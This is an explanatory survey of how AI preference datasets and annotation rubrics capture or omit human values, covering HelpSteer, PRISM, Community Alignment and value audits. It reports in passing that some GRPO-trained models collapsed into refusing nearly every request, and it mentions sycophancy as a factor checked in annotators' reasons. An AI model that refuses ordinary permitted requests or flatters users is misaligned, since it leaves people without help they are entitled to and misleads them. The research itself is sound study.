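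In PRISM (Kirk et al., 2024), participants from many countries talk to several models and score the responses from 1 to 100. They also rate the responses on fluency, factuality, safety, creativity, helpfulness, diversity and how well they reflect the participant's own values. Unusually, this list mentions values directly. But researchers can learn from a single rating for "my values" only that a response offended someone, not whether it offended their faith or their sense of fairness.

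The large set of medical criteria mentioned earlier comes from HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. Physicians wrote the criteria for particular conversations, and the benchmark groups them under accuracy, completeness, communication quality, context awareness and instruction following. People with relevant knowledge therefore made the detailed choices. A physician is well placed to decide that a reply about chest pain must mention emergency care, but has less authority over whether a patient would rather hear a bad prognosis bluntly or gently.

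| Dataset | Who wrote the list | What it records | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic researchers | More helpful and honest response; more harmful response | US crowdworkers |
| Open Assistant | Volunteer project | Quality, creativity, humour and others | Volunteers |
| HelpSteer, HelpSteer2 | NVIDIA researchers | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | Trained contractors |
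| HelpSteer3-Preference | NVIDIA researchers | Overall preference, with a justification | Contractors, including specialists |
| UltraFeedback | Cui and colleagues | Helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following, truthfulness | GPT-4 |
| PRISM | Kirk and colleagues | Overall score and seven attributes, including "values" | Participants from many countries |
| HealthBench | OpenAI and physicians | Prompt-specific criteria under five headings | LLM judge |

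Most of these lists contain some version of usefulness and accuracy. None of them gives faith, fairness or autonomy a dimension of its own.

### How alignment papers treat values

These lists spread well beyond the teams that wrote them. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed how the research literature deals with values. They started from four heavily cited papers, including the two from Anthropic described above, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They kept 94 in which value alignment was a central concern. Two team members read each paper and answered 13 questions about it.

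They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, while 90% treated values as measurable. They also found that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 91% did not say which group's values a model should follow. Many papers used HH-RLHF or adopted "helpful, honest and harmless" as a guiding principle. Anthropic chose this list partly because it was memorable, and it became a default for researchers who gave no reasons of their own for using it.

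Only 29 of the 94 papers reported how many people supplied the ratings, and the number was usually below 100. The review also states that 77% of the papers with human raters omitted this number. The two figures can't both be right, because if 29 papers were the remaining 23%, about 126 papers would have used human raters, more than the 94 in the sample. The count of 29 is the clearer figure, but some of the other 65 papers had no human raters to report.

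The percentages are also less precise than they look. Smart and colleagues put their average agreement at around 85%, but the figures they list for individual questions average about 70%. Agreement was 89% on whether a paper treats values as measurable, 75% on whether it defines them, and 64% on the size of the rater pool. The sampling also matters, because papers that cite the founding work on learning from preferences are likely to treat preferences as data. The finding that most papers leave values undefined would hold despite a fair amount of error, but it describes only this strand of research on AI and values.

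The reviewers' first draft of their rubric had no question about whether a paper defined values, because they assumed that papers on value alignment would at least discuss them. They added the question after an initial round of reading, a change that most annotation projects don't let annotators make.

### How instructions shape the reasons people give

HelpSteer2-Preference lets readers compare the criteria annotators were given with the reasons they wrote down. They first rated both responses on the five attributes, then chose between them and explained the choice. The guidelines ranked following the prompt's instructions first, followed by correctness, formatting and clarity. If two responses tied on everything else, annotators were to prefer the shorter one.

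The guidelines mention personal preference only under the mildest option, "slightly better". Annotators could use this option only if the responses did not differ in following instructions or in correctness. The two consolations from the previous section, one religious and one secular, are equally accurate and clear. Annotators who care deeply about the difference would have to label the one they preferred "slightly better", the same label they would use for a small improvement in formatting.

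Whether a pair is used for training can depend on how many people judge it. The team collected three to five judgments per pair, averaged the three most similar, rounded the result, and excluded the pair if it came to zero. Suppose 60% of annotators slightly prefer the religious consolation (+1) and 40% slightly prefer the secular one (−1). With three annotators, the pair is kept only if all three agree, which has a probability of 0.6³ + 0.4³ = 0.28. The other 72% of the time, the average is one third in either direction, which rounds to zero, so the pair is excluded. With five annotators, at least three will always agree, so the procedure keeps three matching judgments and the pair enters the dataset as if everyone had agreed.

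The team excluded 22% of samples from the dataset because the overall preference was zero, and 10% of tasks because even the three closest judgments were too far apart. These rules remove careless answers, as the team intended, but they can also remove answers that reflect a disagreement about values.

Wang and colleagues had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about 6,618 of the written justifications. According to its answers, 77.5% discussed helpfulness and 61.4% discussed correctness. The team also checked for 24 factors from an earlier study of sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter users or agree with them. Factors close to the HelpSteer attributes, such as relevance or truthfulness, appeared in 90.1% of justifications. Stylistic factors, such as friendliness or humour, appeared in 5.9%, and sycophantic ones, such as agreeing with the user's beliefs, in 1.4%.

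The team took this as a sign that its guidance to focus on substance had worked, which is a reasonable reading for a dataset meant to reward accurate and useful answers. But the numbers are weak evidence of what the annotators value. The annotators had just rated five attributes and had a list of priorities in front of them, so they were likely to explain their preferences in those terms. For example, someone who preferred a reply because it respected a family's wishes could truthfully write that it was "more relevant".

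The analysis could also miss other reasons. None of the 24 factors concerns faith, fairness or autonomy, so a justification that mentioned one of these would not be recorded under that name. The team analysed one justification per task, from an annotator whose choice matched the overall result, so the analysis leaves out the reasons of annotators who disagreed. However, many prompts may not have involved values such as faith or fairness. The examples in the guidelines ask about photosynthesis and the benefits of renewable energy.

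A comparison group could help separate these explanations. If some annotators chose between the same responses without seeing the attributes or priorities, a researcher could check whether their reasons were more varied. The study had no such group, so the 90.1% may reflect the instructions, the prompts, the annotators' own priorities or some mixture.

### Vague terms and the power to define them

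Critics object that words such as "harmless" are too vague to guide anyone, and that their vagueness benefits the companies that use them. Smart and colleagues collect several versions of this criticism. Kirk and colleagues argued in 2023 that "alignment" is an empty signifier, a term with no agreed content that people can fill with whatever meaning they like. Lindström and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers oversimplify harm and apply the idea inconsistently, settling for the least harmful option without asking what causes the harm. In the HH-RLHF task, for example, workers recorded which of two responses was more harmful, but not who would have been hurt or how.

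The complaint is also about control. Smart and colleagues quote researchers who describe current training as relying on values "curated by a small set of AI researchers". They also cite the argument that commercial incentives can turn alignment work into product development. The HelpSteer team left out humour because it could be counterproductive in formal business settings, which shows how a commercial use can influence a general-purpose list of dimensions. The choice may still have been right for the tasks they were working on.

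Smart and colleagues also worry that governments may accept a company's claim of alignment without checking it. They report that the European Parliament chose an Anthropic model to provide access to its archives because the company described its training method as aligned with values, and that nobody had independently evaluated the method.

A precise definition of "helpful" makes it clear to annotators what to do, but it gives more power to whoever writes it. NVIDIA's detailed guidelines have this problem. HH-RLHF leaves the term undefined, which gives annotators more say, but then nobody can be sure what their answers mean. Involving more people in writing definitions could spread that power without making the definitions less precise.

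Smart and colleagues would go further and describe values within the social settings that give them meaning, as anthropologists do. They found such descriptions in only 3% of the papers they reviewed. They did not test whether this approach would produce usable training data.

### The case for fixed dimensions

One practical argument for fixed dimensions is that rating responses can take fewer judgments than comparing them. Comparing every pair among n responses takes n(n − 1)/2 judgments, while rating each response once takes n. Four responses need six comparisons or four ratings, and ten need 45 comparisons or ten ratings. The HelpSteer team gave this as a reason for rating responses independently. These counts overstate the saving, because each HelpSteer rating involved five scores and developers don't have to compare every pair.

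Researchers can also compare and combine separate ratings. The HelpSteer team converted Open Assistant's labels to its own scale and trained one model to predict nine labels, including humour, toxicity and verbosity, from the two datasets. A developer can then ask for a humorous answer in one setting and a brief one in another.

Reliability is a less clear advantage. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. HelpSteer2-Preference used a version that penalises large disagreements more. Even with detailed guidelines, the raw preferences scored only 0.489. The figure rose to 0.843 after the team kept only the three most similar judgments per task and removed tasks where even those were far apart, and to 0.878 after it removed ties. HelpSteer3-Preference reports 0.890 after similar filtering, and its team describes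 large disagreement as a sign that a task was "overly subjective" or that annotators had missed something. Much of the final agreement comes from filtering out disagreement, so these figures don't show how much the instructions helped.

A published list also makes it easier to hold someone responsible for the choice of dimensions. The HelpSteer paper explains why it leaves out humour, so readers can dispute the reason. Without a definition, someone still has to decide which response is better, but it is much harder to question the ideas of helpfulness held by roughly 20 anonymous crowdworkers.

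The strongest recent argument for specific dimensions draws on survey research. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of the judgments developers collect for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are not preferences. People often answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, giving what psychologists call non-attitudes. People also construct preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

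In one of the paper's examples, a PRISM participant rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, one annotator gave 100 to a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. The researchers examined 44 cases in which PRISM participants changed their rating of identical material by at least 15 points, and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They chose these cases because the ratings were inconsistent, so the counts can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are overall. The classification also depended on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could have a real preference about the material.

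Another problem is that annotators can interpret broad terms differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" might mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each could apply their own meaning consistently, so asking them again would not reveal the mismatch. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend replacing broad judgments such as "high quality" with separate ratings for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and clear writing, along with concrete examples. They also suggest interviewing annotators about how they understand the terms.

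They did not test whether this makes judgments more stable, and their data give conflicting evidence. On pairs of similar prompts, the typical PRISM participant gave scores at least 15 points apart 56.4% of the time, compared with 36.7% for the typical PluriHarms annotator. They suggest that overall ratings, as in PRISM, involve more kinds of judgment than ratings of harm alone. But pooling the pairs in the paper's main analysis reverses the order, with 19.9% for PRISM and 35.7% for PluriHarms. The two datasets also differ in what people were rating.

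Naming a dimension does not ensure stable ratings either. The reactor ratings used a scale for a single named quality, harmfulness. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

The same research gives designers a reason not to add a dimension for every value they can think of. An annotator who has to rate a soup recipe for its respect for tradition will probably enter a number even without an opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend offering an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option and tracking how often annotators use it. Frequent use would suggest that the item is ambiguous or the criterion is unclear.

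## When the responses on offer do not differ in values

If every candidate response were secular, a developer would learn nothing about who wants religious comfort, even after giving faith its own rubric dimension, recruiting annotators from every religion, and recording who made each choice. Annotators would give all the responses the same score for religious content and choose between them on other grounds, such as warmth or length.

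In the Bradley–Terry model, a choice depends only on the gap between the two responses' scores. Each feature j adds θ_j (φ_Aj − φ_Bj) to that gap, where θ_j is the person's weight on the feature and φ_Aj − φ_Bj is how much the responses differ in it. If A and B are equally religious, religion adds nothing, however much the person cares about it. A devout annotator and an atheist with otherwise identical tastes would choose A equally often. Collecting more such pairs wouldn't show how the two annotators differ, and neither would making every candidate equally religious. Choices can reveal a preference about a feature only when the candidates differ in it.

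Developers rarely write the candidate responses themselves. They usually send the same prompt to one or more models several times and rely on chance to make the answers differ. A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely next word. The resulting data can therefore record a difference in values only if the values in a model's answers vary enough from one attempt to the next.

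### Two dimensions from the World Values Survey

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured this variation and compared it with what people prefer. The team, mostly at Meta, used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had drawn from the World Values Survey. Inglehart and Welzel (2005), in *Exploring the Unknown*, describe them as follows:

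- **Traditional versus secular-rational values.** Traditional societies emphasise religion, ties between parents and children, deference to authority and national pride. They reject divorce, abortion and euthanasia. Secular-rational societies have the opposite preferences.
- **Survival versus self-expression values.** Societies at the survival end emphasise economic and physical security and hard work, and are less trusting and less tolerant of outsiders. Societies at the self-expression end put more weight on tolerance, imagination and quality of life.

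*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several of the survey questions behind these dimensions, including how important God is in the respondent's life and whether the respondent would sign a petition. In Inglehart's earlier work, the two dimensions accounted for more than half of the variation between countries on over twenty measures of basic values.

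They are still broad summaries of whole societies. Someone can worry about money without distrusting foreigners, so a single "survival" score lumps together values that individuals may hold separately.

### What 15,000 people chose

Zhang and colleagues began with an exploratory study of about 200 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants judged prepared responses and could describe a better one if none suited them. The team considered four value dimensions, and the two from Inglehart and Welzel distinguished people's preferences most clearly.

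For the main survey, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each country, in samples that matched the adult population on characteristics such as age, gender and education. The researchers prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom" or a request for productivity tips. Each prompt came with four responses from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The researchers hand-picked three from answers that the model wrote to reflect different values, one for each end of a dimension and one balanced. The fourth was the model's default answer. The two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions accounted for 70% of the response sets, and the rest concerned individualism or gender roles.

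Each participant saw 20 of the prompts and chose a favourite response to each. A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5, and a traditional or survival one 0. A participant's position on each dimension was the average of these scores. In every country, the positions centred near "balanced" but spread well into all four combinations of values.

Dimensions designed to describe differences between nations showed little difference between these countries, perhaps because the prompts were everyday and non-political. A developer who assigned each country one set of values would have missed most of the disagreement.

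The spread between individuals is uncertain because each person's scores rest on few choices. Participants chose the default answer 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, and the main analysis leaves out all of those cases. An American participant would have seen about 14 relevant prompts. If the default was equally popular on those, only five or six choices remain, split between two dimensions. With about three choices behind each score, even people with identical tastes would often get different scores by chance. The survey is good evidence that many people choose traditional and survival-oriented responses when they can, but weaker evidence that particular people do so consistently.

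Including the default choices shifted scores towards self-expression, because the default answers mostly leaned that way. However, a substantial share of people in each country remained on the survival side, and scores on the traditional dimension stayed balanced.

### What 21 models wrote

The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models available in early 2025, including some from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced response that participants had seen. Its judgments had matched the researchers' own labels 80–91% of the time, depending on language and dimension.

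In English, almost all the models' average scores fell in the corner that combines secular-rational and self-expression values. Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each dimension and found that only 41% of participants scored at least that high on both. This figure measures how much the range of model averages overlaps with the range of human averages, not the share of answers that people liked.

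Annotators usually see at most four sampled answers, so a more direct test for data collection is whether a set of four contains any variety. Averaged across models, only 15% of sets included a traditional response and 30% included a survival-oriented one. If each answer had the same independent chance q of being traditional, the chance of at least one in a set of four would be 1 − (1 − q)⁴, so 15% would imply a q of about 4%. An annotator would then have to read 23 answers to have a 60% chance of seeing a traditional one.

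Raising the temperature did not reliably help, because random changes in wording don't necessarily change the values a response expresses. For the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", all four of GPT-4o's sampled answers began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. An annotator who thinks people should get back to work had no response to choose that reflected that view.

Language made more difference. Models mostly stayed in the same corner in French, Italian and Portuguese, but some moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi. When asked to introduce a paper on Wikipedia, a small Llama model praised inclusivity and civic engagement in English but emphasised free access and saving time in Hindi.

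### How strong is the evidence of sameness?

Other studies have found similar answers across models, though most compared the text of the answers rather than the values expressed in them. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that models repeat themselves and resemble one another on open-ended prompts. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found the same general pattern in 23 models and 13 languages.

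Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same prompt share a topic and vocabulary, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of answer pairs with different ideas still passed the original Hivemind study's threshold for convergence. Ordinary pairs in that study passed it two to three times as often, so shared topic and vocabulary don't explain all of the similarity. In their own test, 80.5% of 750 metaphors for time from 15 models involved a river, but the rest included dozens of less common ideas.

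*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares the value profiles of people and models. The models clustered tightly at the edge of the human range, near the more optimistic and open-minded profiles, although smaller open models were more scattered. This result and the survey together make it likely that the narrow range of values isn't just an effect of the 60 prompts or of GPT-4o's judgments.

Preference training may be part of the reason the responses on offer are so similar. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators tend to favour conventional text even when the alternatives are equally correct. A model trained on their choices would then produce more conventional candidates for the next dataset, leaving the next annotators with even less variety. But this narrowing isn't inevitable, since the paper also found that fine-tuning on examples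 can bring a model's diversity closer to that of the target data.

### Training on candidates that agree

To test how limited variety affects training, Zhang and colleagues tried to teach models each of the four values using prompts from PRISM. These prompts were a demanding test because PRISM deliberately collects conversations about values and controversies. The original responses should also have been unusually varied, since participants rated answers from up to four different models in the opening turn (*PRISM-X*, 2026).

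The researchers compared three sets of candidate responses to the opening prompts: four sampled from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the original PRISM responses from 21 models, and four generated by the same Llama model with a new method described below. In every case, the GPT-4o judge replaced the annotator and picked the response that best expressed the target value. Its instructions were perfectly clear, so any large difference between the results should come from the candidates.

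They used each dataset to adapt two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, in four ways:

- Prompt steering places ten prompts and their chosen responses in the model's instructions and leaves the model itself unchanged.
- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the chosen responses.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to make chosen responses more likely relative to rejected ones.
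- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model write several new answers and rewards those that the judge rates above the others. Here the judge compared each answer with a candidate from the dataset.

The judge then compared the adapted model with the original on new prompts. A win rate of 50% means adaptation made no difference. The table shows the win rates from Zhang and colleagues, averaged over all four methods and both models.

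| Target value | Sampled, one model | Original PRISM, 21 models | New method, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 51% | 59% |
| Traditional | 51% | 55% | 72% |
| Self-expression | 57% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 50% | 59% | 73% |

The secular-rational row shows that a value can be very common in the data and still be hard to learn. Nearly all the sampled candidates were secular, so the chosen and rejected responses hardly differed on that value. Using 21 models instead of one helped somewhat with traditional and survival values, but not with the other two.

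Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that all four methods fail on sampled candidates is slightly too strong. DPO reached a win rate of 68% for self-expression with the smaller model, and GRPO reached 65% for survival with the original PRISM answers. The new candidates gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model. The exception was prompt steering of the smaller model towards survival values, where they reached 43%, compared with 49% for the original PRISM answers.

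The GRPO results are the hardest to interpret. Models trained on sampled candidates for traditional or survival values tended to collapse into refusing requests, and in some runs they answered "no" to almost everything. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model prevented this, but such a penalty also limits how much a model can learn. DPO gives a cleaner comparison because its settings did not change with the candidates. For traditional values, the smaller model's win rate under DPO was 49% with sampled candidates, 56% with the original PRISM answers and 81% with the new ones.

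### Negatively correlated sampling

The new method, negatively correlated sampling, makes a response less likely when another of the same kind is already included. In ordinary sampling, a model writes each answer without access to the others, so a secular first answer does not make a secular second answer less likely.

To get responses that differed in values, Zhang and colleagues gave a model the user's message and the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They also told it to mark where each response began. The model wrote all four in a single output, which the researchers split at the markers to form a candidate set. Each word a language model writes depends on everything already in its output, so earlier responses could influence later ones.

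Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that GPT-4o could represent variety that it did not produce one answer at a time, which helps explain why generating many responses in a single output works better. Asked repeatedly for a random whole number from 1 to 100, the model answered 42 in 78% of calls. They also asked it for options in specified proportions, such as 70% A and 30% B. With one option per call, the results missed the target by an average of 0.52 on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. When the model listed many examples in a single call, the error fell to 0.03.

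On the 60 survey prompts, the new instruction raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60% and the share with a survival-oriented response from 30% to 53%, although it mentioned neither value. For the procrastination prompt, GPT-4o's new set included one answer that treated chatting as a needed break, one that offered to talk through the task, one that suggested working for just five minutes, and one that said life isn't all about productivity.

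Spreading out the responses probably explains only part of this gain. If 4% of answers were traditional, as in the calculation above, placing each one in a different set would cover at most 16% of sets. To reach 60%, the model also had to write traditional responses much more often. The words "diverse values" therefore matter as much as the single output, and their effect depends on the model.

### The Community Alignment dataset

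Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, an open dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators from the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are not in English. In the first turn of a conversation, annotators chose among three negatively correlated responses and a default one. In later turns, the method produced all four responses.

The instructions told annotators to rely on their own opinions, not on what a company might value, and gave them no list of dimensions. Annotators explained their choices in 44% of comparisons, which gives researchers some evidence of their reasons. At least ten people judged the same responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where they disagreed. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM. However, annotators recorded only their favourite of the four responses.

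Other choices still limit which values can appear. Annotators wrote many of the prompts themselves and were encouraged to discuss topics such as religion, family or politics. For the prepared prompts, however, the researchers told Llama to avoid subjects including politics, human rights and mental or emotional health, where values often conflict.

The annotators also did not represent their countries' populations. All had to know some English, and most had completed higher education. People over 55 struggled enough with the software to need help by video call. The researchers ran a second round of recruitment and selected subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance education.

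### How far the remedy goes

The study uses two predefined dimensions to show that existing data miss differences in values. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this reliance on predefined dimensions and argue that it suits a negative result, because a dataset that can't capture even two broad, well-known dimensions is unlikely to capture subtler ones. Better coverage of these two dimensions doesn't show that the new candidates cover values such as candour or proportional fairness, so the researchers describe their positive result as comparatively weak. They give examples of responses that differ in ways that fit neither dimension, such as those about procrastination, but they did not measure how many other values the candidates cover. Even on the two dimensions they measured, 40% of sets still had no traditional response and 47% had no survival-oriented one.

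One Llama model wrote every candidate in Community Alignment, so annotators could only choose among that model's ideas of diverse values, which may be narrow. *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation* (2026) asked image models to depict values and compared the images with situations that people in several cultures had associated with those values. People's answers were as varied as about 15 equally common situations per value, while the models' images were as varied as about 3.5. For "success", people mentioned sport, exams and careers, but the models mostly drew office work. The numbers may not carry over to text, but a language model could still write four responses that express different values, each through a cliché. An annotator might then reject a religious response because it is clichéd, even if they don't object to the religion.

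Responses that differ in one value may be identical in another. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how far responses agreed with claims that users made. The two responses tied on this measure in 69.8% of the pairs they examined from Community Alignment, compared with 39.6% in HH-RLHF and 51.8% in Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between models. Part of the gap may come from differences in the prompts. But a researcher could learn little from most of the Community Alignment pairs about whether people prefer a candid challenge to polite agreement.

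Another approach starts from people's survey answers. *PLURAL* (2026) uses language models to turn answers to international values surveys, from 100 people in each of 20 countries, into prompts with preferred and rejected responses. The range of values therefore comes from survey respondents rather than from what a model treats as diverse, though the survey questions still limit it. The method also assumes that people's survey answers predict which chatbot responses they would choose. The Community Alignment survey gives some reason to doubt this, since dimensions that separate countries in the World Values Survey did not separate them on everyday prompts.

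It is also unclear how much the more varied candidates reveal about individual people. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, fitted a reward model to the English choices of 200 Community Alignment annotators, with one part shared by everyone and another specific to each person. The shared part predicted about 67% of new choices correctly, compared with 64% for an existing reward model. The personal parts did not measurably improve the predictions, even for annotators with more than 200 comparisons. The same method recovered differences well in a test on simulated people with opposing tastes.

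Eldagla and colleagues caution that real differences could be weaker than the simulated ones or take a form that their method misses. Their result could also arise because the GPT-4o judge in the training experiments always judged by one value, whereas a person choosing between the same four responses may care more about which is useful or well written.

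## Audits of which values the datasets leave out

Developers need to know which values are missing from their data before they can add them. Some researchers have looked for gaps by labelling existing datasets with a list of values. Others have asked people to rate responses on dimensions that the usual rubrics lack.

### A first count

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) carried out the first large audit of the human values in preference data. To get a list of values, they searched nine journals, most of them in philosophy and ethics, for the phrase "human value" and collected 2,361 articles. They removed duplicates, inaccessible articles, non-research items, and 1,623 articles that had little bearing on values in AI, which left 120. They labeled each remaining article with the main value it discussed, then grouped similar values into seven categories.

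Five researchers then labelled 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF, giving each one the value that seemed dominant.

| Category | Examples of what it covers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | Facts for immediate practical use | 36.96% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | Learning for deeper understanding, skill, creativity | 30.75% |
| Duty and accountability | Obeying the law, avoiding harm, privacy | 9.52% |
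| Civility and tolerance | Courtesy, restraint, humility | 7.61% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | Compassion, kindness, generosity | 6.09% |
| Well-being and peace | Health, happiness, security | 5.94% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | Equality, fairness, autonomy, dignity | 3.12% |

The team trained a classifier based on RoBERTa, a small language model, on these labels and ran it on three whole datasets: HH-RLHF, OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons (questions that a model answered with the help of a web browser) and Alpaca GPT-4 (instructions with answers written by GPT-4). Justice and rights appeared least often in all three, at 1.76% of texts in HH-RLHF, 0.04% in WebGPT (about eight of 19,578) and 0.17% in Alpaca GPT-4.

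People checked 500 of the classifier's labels and judged 84% correct. The classifier scored about 0.63 on empathy, about 0.65 on well-being, and at least 0.8 on each of the other five categories, using a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms (1 is perfect).

Obi and colleagues conclude that the datasets underrepresent social and civic values. They accept that this won't necessarily make a model worse at every task, but they worry about uses that call for ethical reasoning, such as medicine and law enforcement.

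### What the shares measure

Before the main round of labelling, all five researchers labelled the same 200 texts. Their agreement was 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This high score shows that people who have discussed the categories at length can apply them consistently, but not that the categories are the right ones.

Giving each text only one label hides any other value it involves. In one of the team's examples, a user asks where to get a flu vaccination. This counts as information seeking, although the user presumably cares about health. A question about the fastest way to lose ten pounds counts as well-being. If 15% of conversations involved health but it dominated in only 6%, the audit would report 6%.

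The label also doesn't show whether the response supports the value. In one conversation, a user asked how to make society less beneficial to women, and the preferred response suggested changing the definition of a woman. The researchers give this as an example of an unethical response in the data, but they labeled it civility and tolerance, the same label they gave to a refusal to compare Latinos to animals. The 7.61% therefore includes responses that violate the value as well as ones that uphold it.

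The biggest problem appears when we compare the responses that annotators chose with the ones they rejected. The shares in the table do not separate the two, but the classifier's results do:

| Category | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% |
| Justice and rights | 1.76% | 1.76% |

These shares are almost no evidence of what annotators preferred. The two texts in an HH-RLHF pair begin with the same conversation and differ only in the final reply. The classifier processed at most 128 tokens of each text, roughly 100 words, so in a long conversation it may not have reached that reply.

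The audit is better evidence about prompts than about rubrics. Most texts concern information, as expected, since Anthropic asked many of its workers to seek help from a model and WebGPT consists of questions. If users rarely ask about justice, annotators have few chances to disagree about it, whatever dimensions the rubric contains.

The figures are rough even as counts of topics. If 1.76% of the texts in HH-RLHF were really about justice, a random sample of 6,501 would contain about 114 of them. The researchers found 203, far more than chance would explain. Either the classifier missed many texts about justice or the sample differed from the rest of the dataset.

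### Pairs that differ on a company's own values

Comparing the responses within each pair is more informative than labelling texts one by one, because it shows where choosing between them could have revealed a preference. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave.

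The researchers started with 211 principles from the constitution. A language model kept the 106 that described a single trait, were visible in a single exchange, and had an opposite that a model would not refuse to write. They removed seven more by hand and merged duplicates. The final list includes giving honest feedback on creative work, avoiding a preachy tone, and respecting a user's chosen approach after voicing concerns.

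The team then took 334,610 English pairs from six datasets, one per prompt. For each value, an LLM judge (Qwen-3.6-27B, an open-weight model) decided whether response A or response B followed the value better, or whether there was no clear difference. A pair counted as relevant to a value if the judge's probabilities for A and B were at least 0.5 apart.

| Dataset | Pairs judged | Relevant to at least one value |
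|---|---|---|
| WildFeedback | 20,181 | 94.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 61,135 | 92.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,162 | 90.1% |
| HH-RLHF | 42,537 | 86.5% |
| Community Alignment | 126,688 | 82.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 73,907 | 66.9% |
| All six | 334,610 | 82.3% |

HelpSteer2 scores responses on only five attributes, yet nine in ten of its pairs differ on at least one of the constitution's 66 values. Some of these values overlap with the attributes. Avoiding unnecessary padding, for example, is close to verbosity. Others, such as giving honest feedback when a user is emotionally invested, have no attribute of their own.

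The overall figure of 82.3% is less impressive than it looks, because a pair counts if it differs on just one of the 66 values. If the values were independent and equally common, pairs would need to differ on each one only 2.6% of the time to reach 82.3%. A judge that wrongly reported a difference on each value 2.6% of the time would produce the same figure, even if no pair differed on any value.

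A high total can also hide values with very few pairs. Liu and colleagues wanted 4,000 pairs for each value, with no pair used twice. They managed this for 49 values and dropped the other 17 because the public datasets did not represent them well enough. Those 17 were not necessarily absent from the datasets. More of them would have qualified with a smaller target, and some may have fallen short because pairs that fit them were assigned to values with similar content.

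The relabelling shows where the responses differ, but not whether those differences affected the original annotators' choices. An annotator may have chosen the less preachy of two responses because it was also more accurate.

### Training on one value at a time

Liu and colleagues used the 49 sets to test whether the relabelled pairs carried enough information to teach each value. They trained four open models with DPO, one value at a time. For comparison, they fine-tuned the models on synthetic conversations written to demonstrate each value. They then tested the models on 11,188 scenarios in which two values called for different actions.

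Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that training achieved. If a model's score on a value rises from a to a′, on a scale from 0 to 1, the result is

(a′ − a) / (1 − a)

A model whose score rises from 0.60 to 0.72 has made 30% of the possible improvement. If the score falls, the researchers divide the change by the starting score instead, so −1 means the model never follows the value.

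Models improved on the value used for training by an average of 26% to 42%, depending on the model and the method. Ordinary preference data can therefore be used to teach a model many values that were not in the data's original rubric, if the pairs are relabeled.

Training on one value also changed others. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, DPO had an average effect of 0.33 on the target value and an average absolute effect of 0.18 on the others. The worst result was −0.79, meaning the model lost 79% of its original score on a value.

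A dimension for one value may not cover others that sound similar. In the study, the similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted how far training on one would carry over to the other, with a correlation of 0.05. Comparisons of the models' internal activity when they followed or opposed each value predicted this better, with a correlation of 0.45.

### Ratings on three extra dimensions

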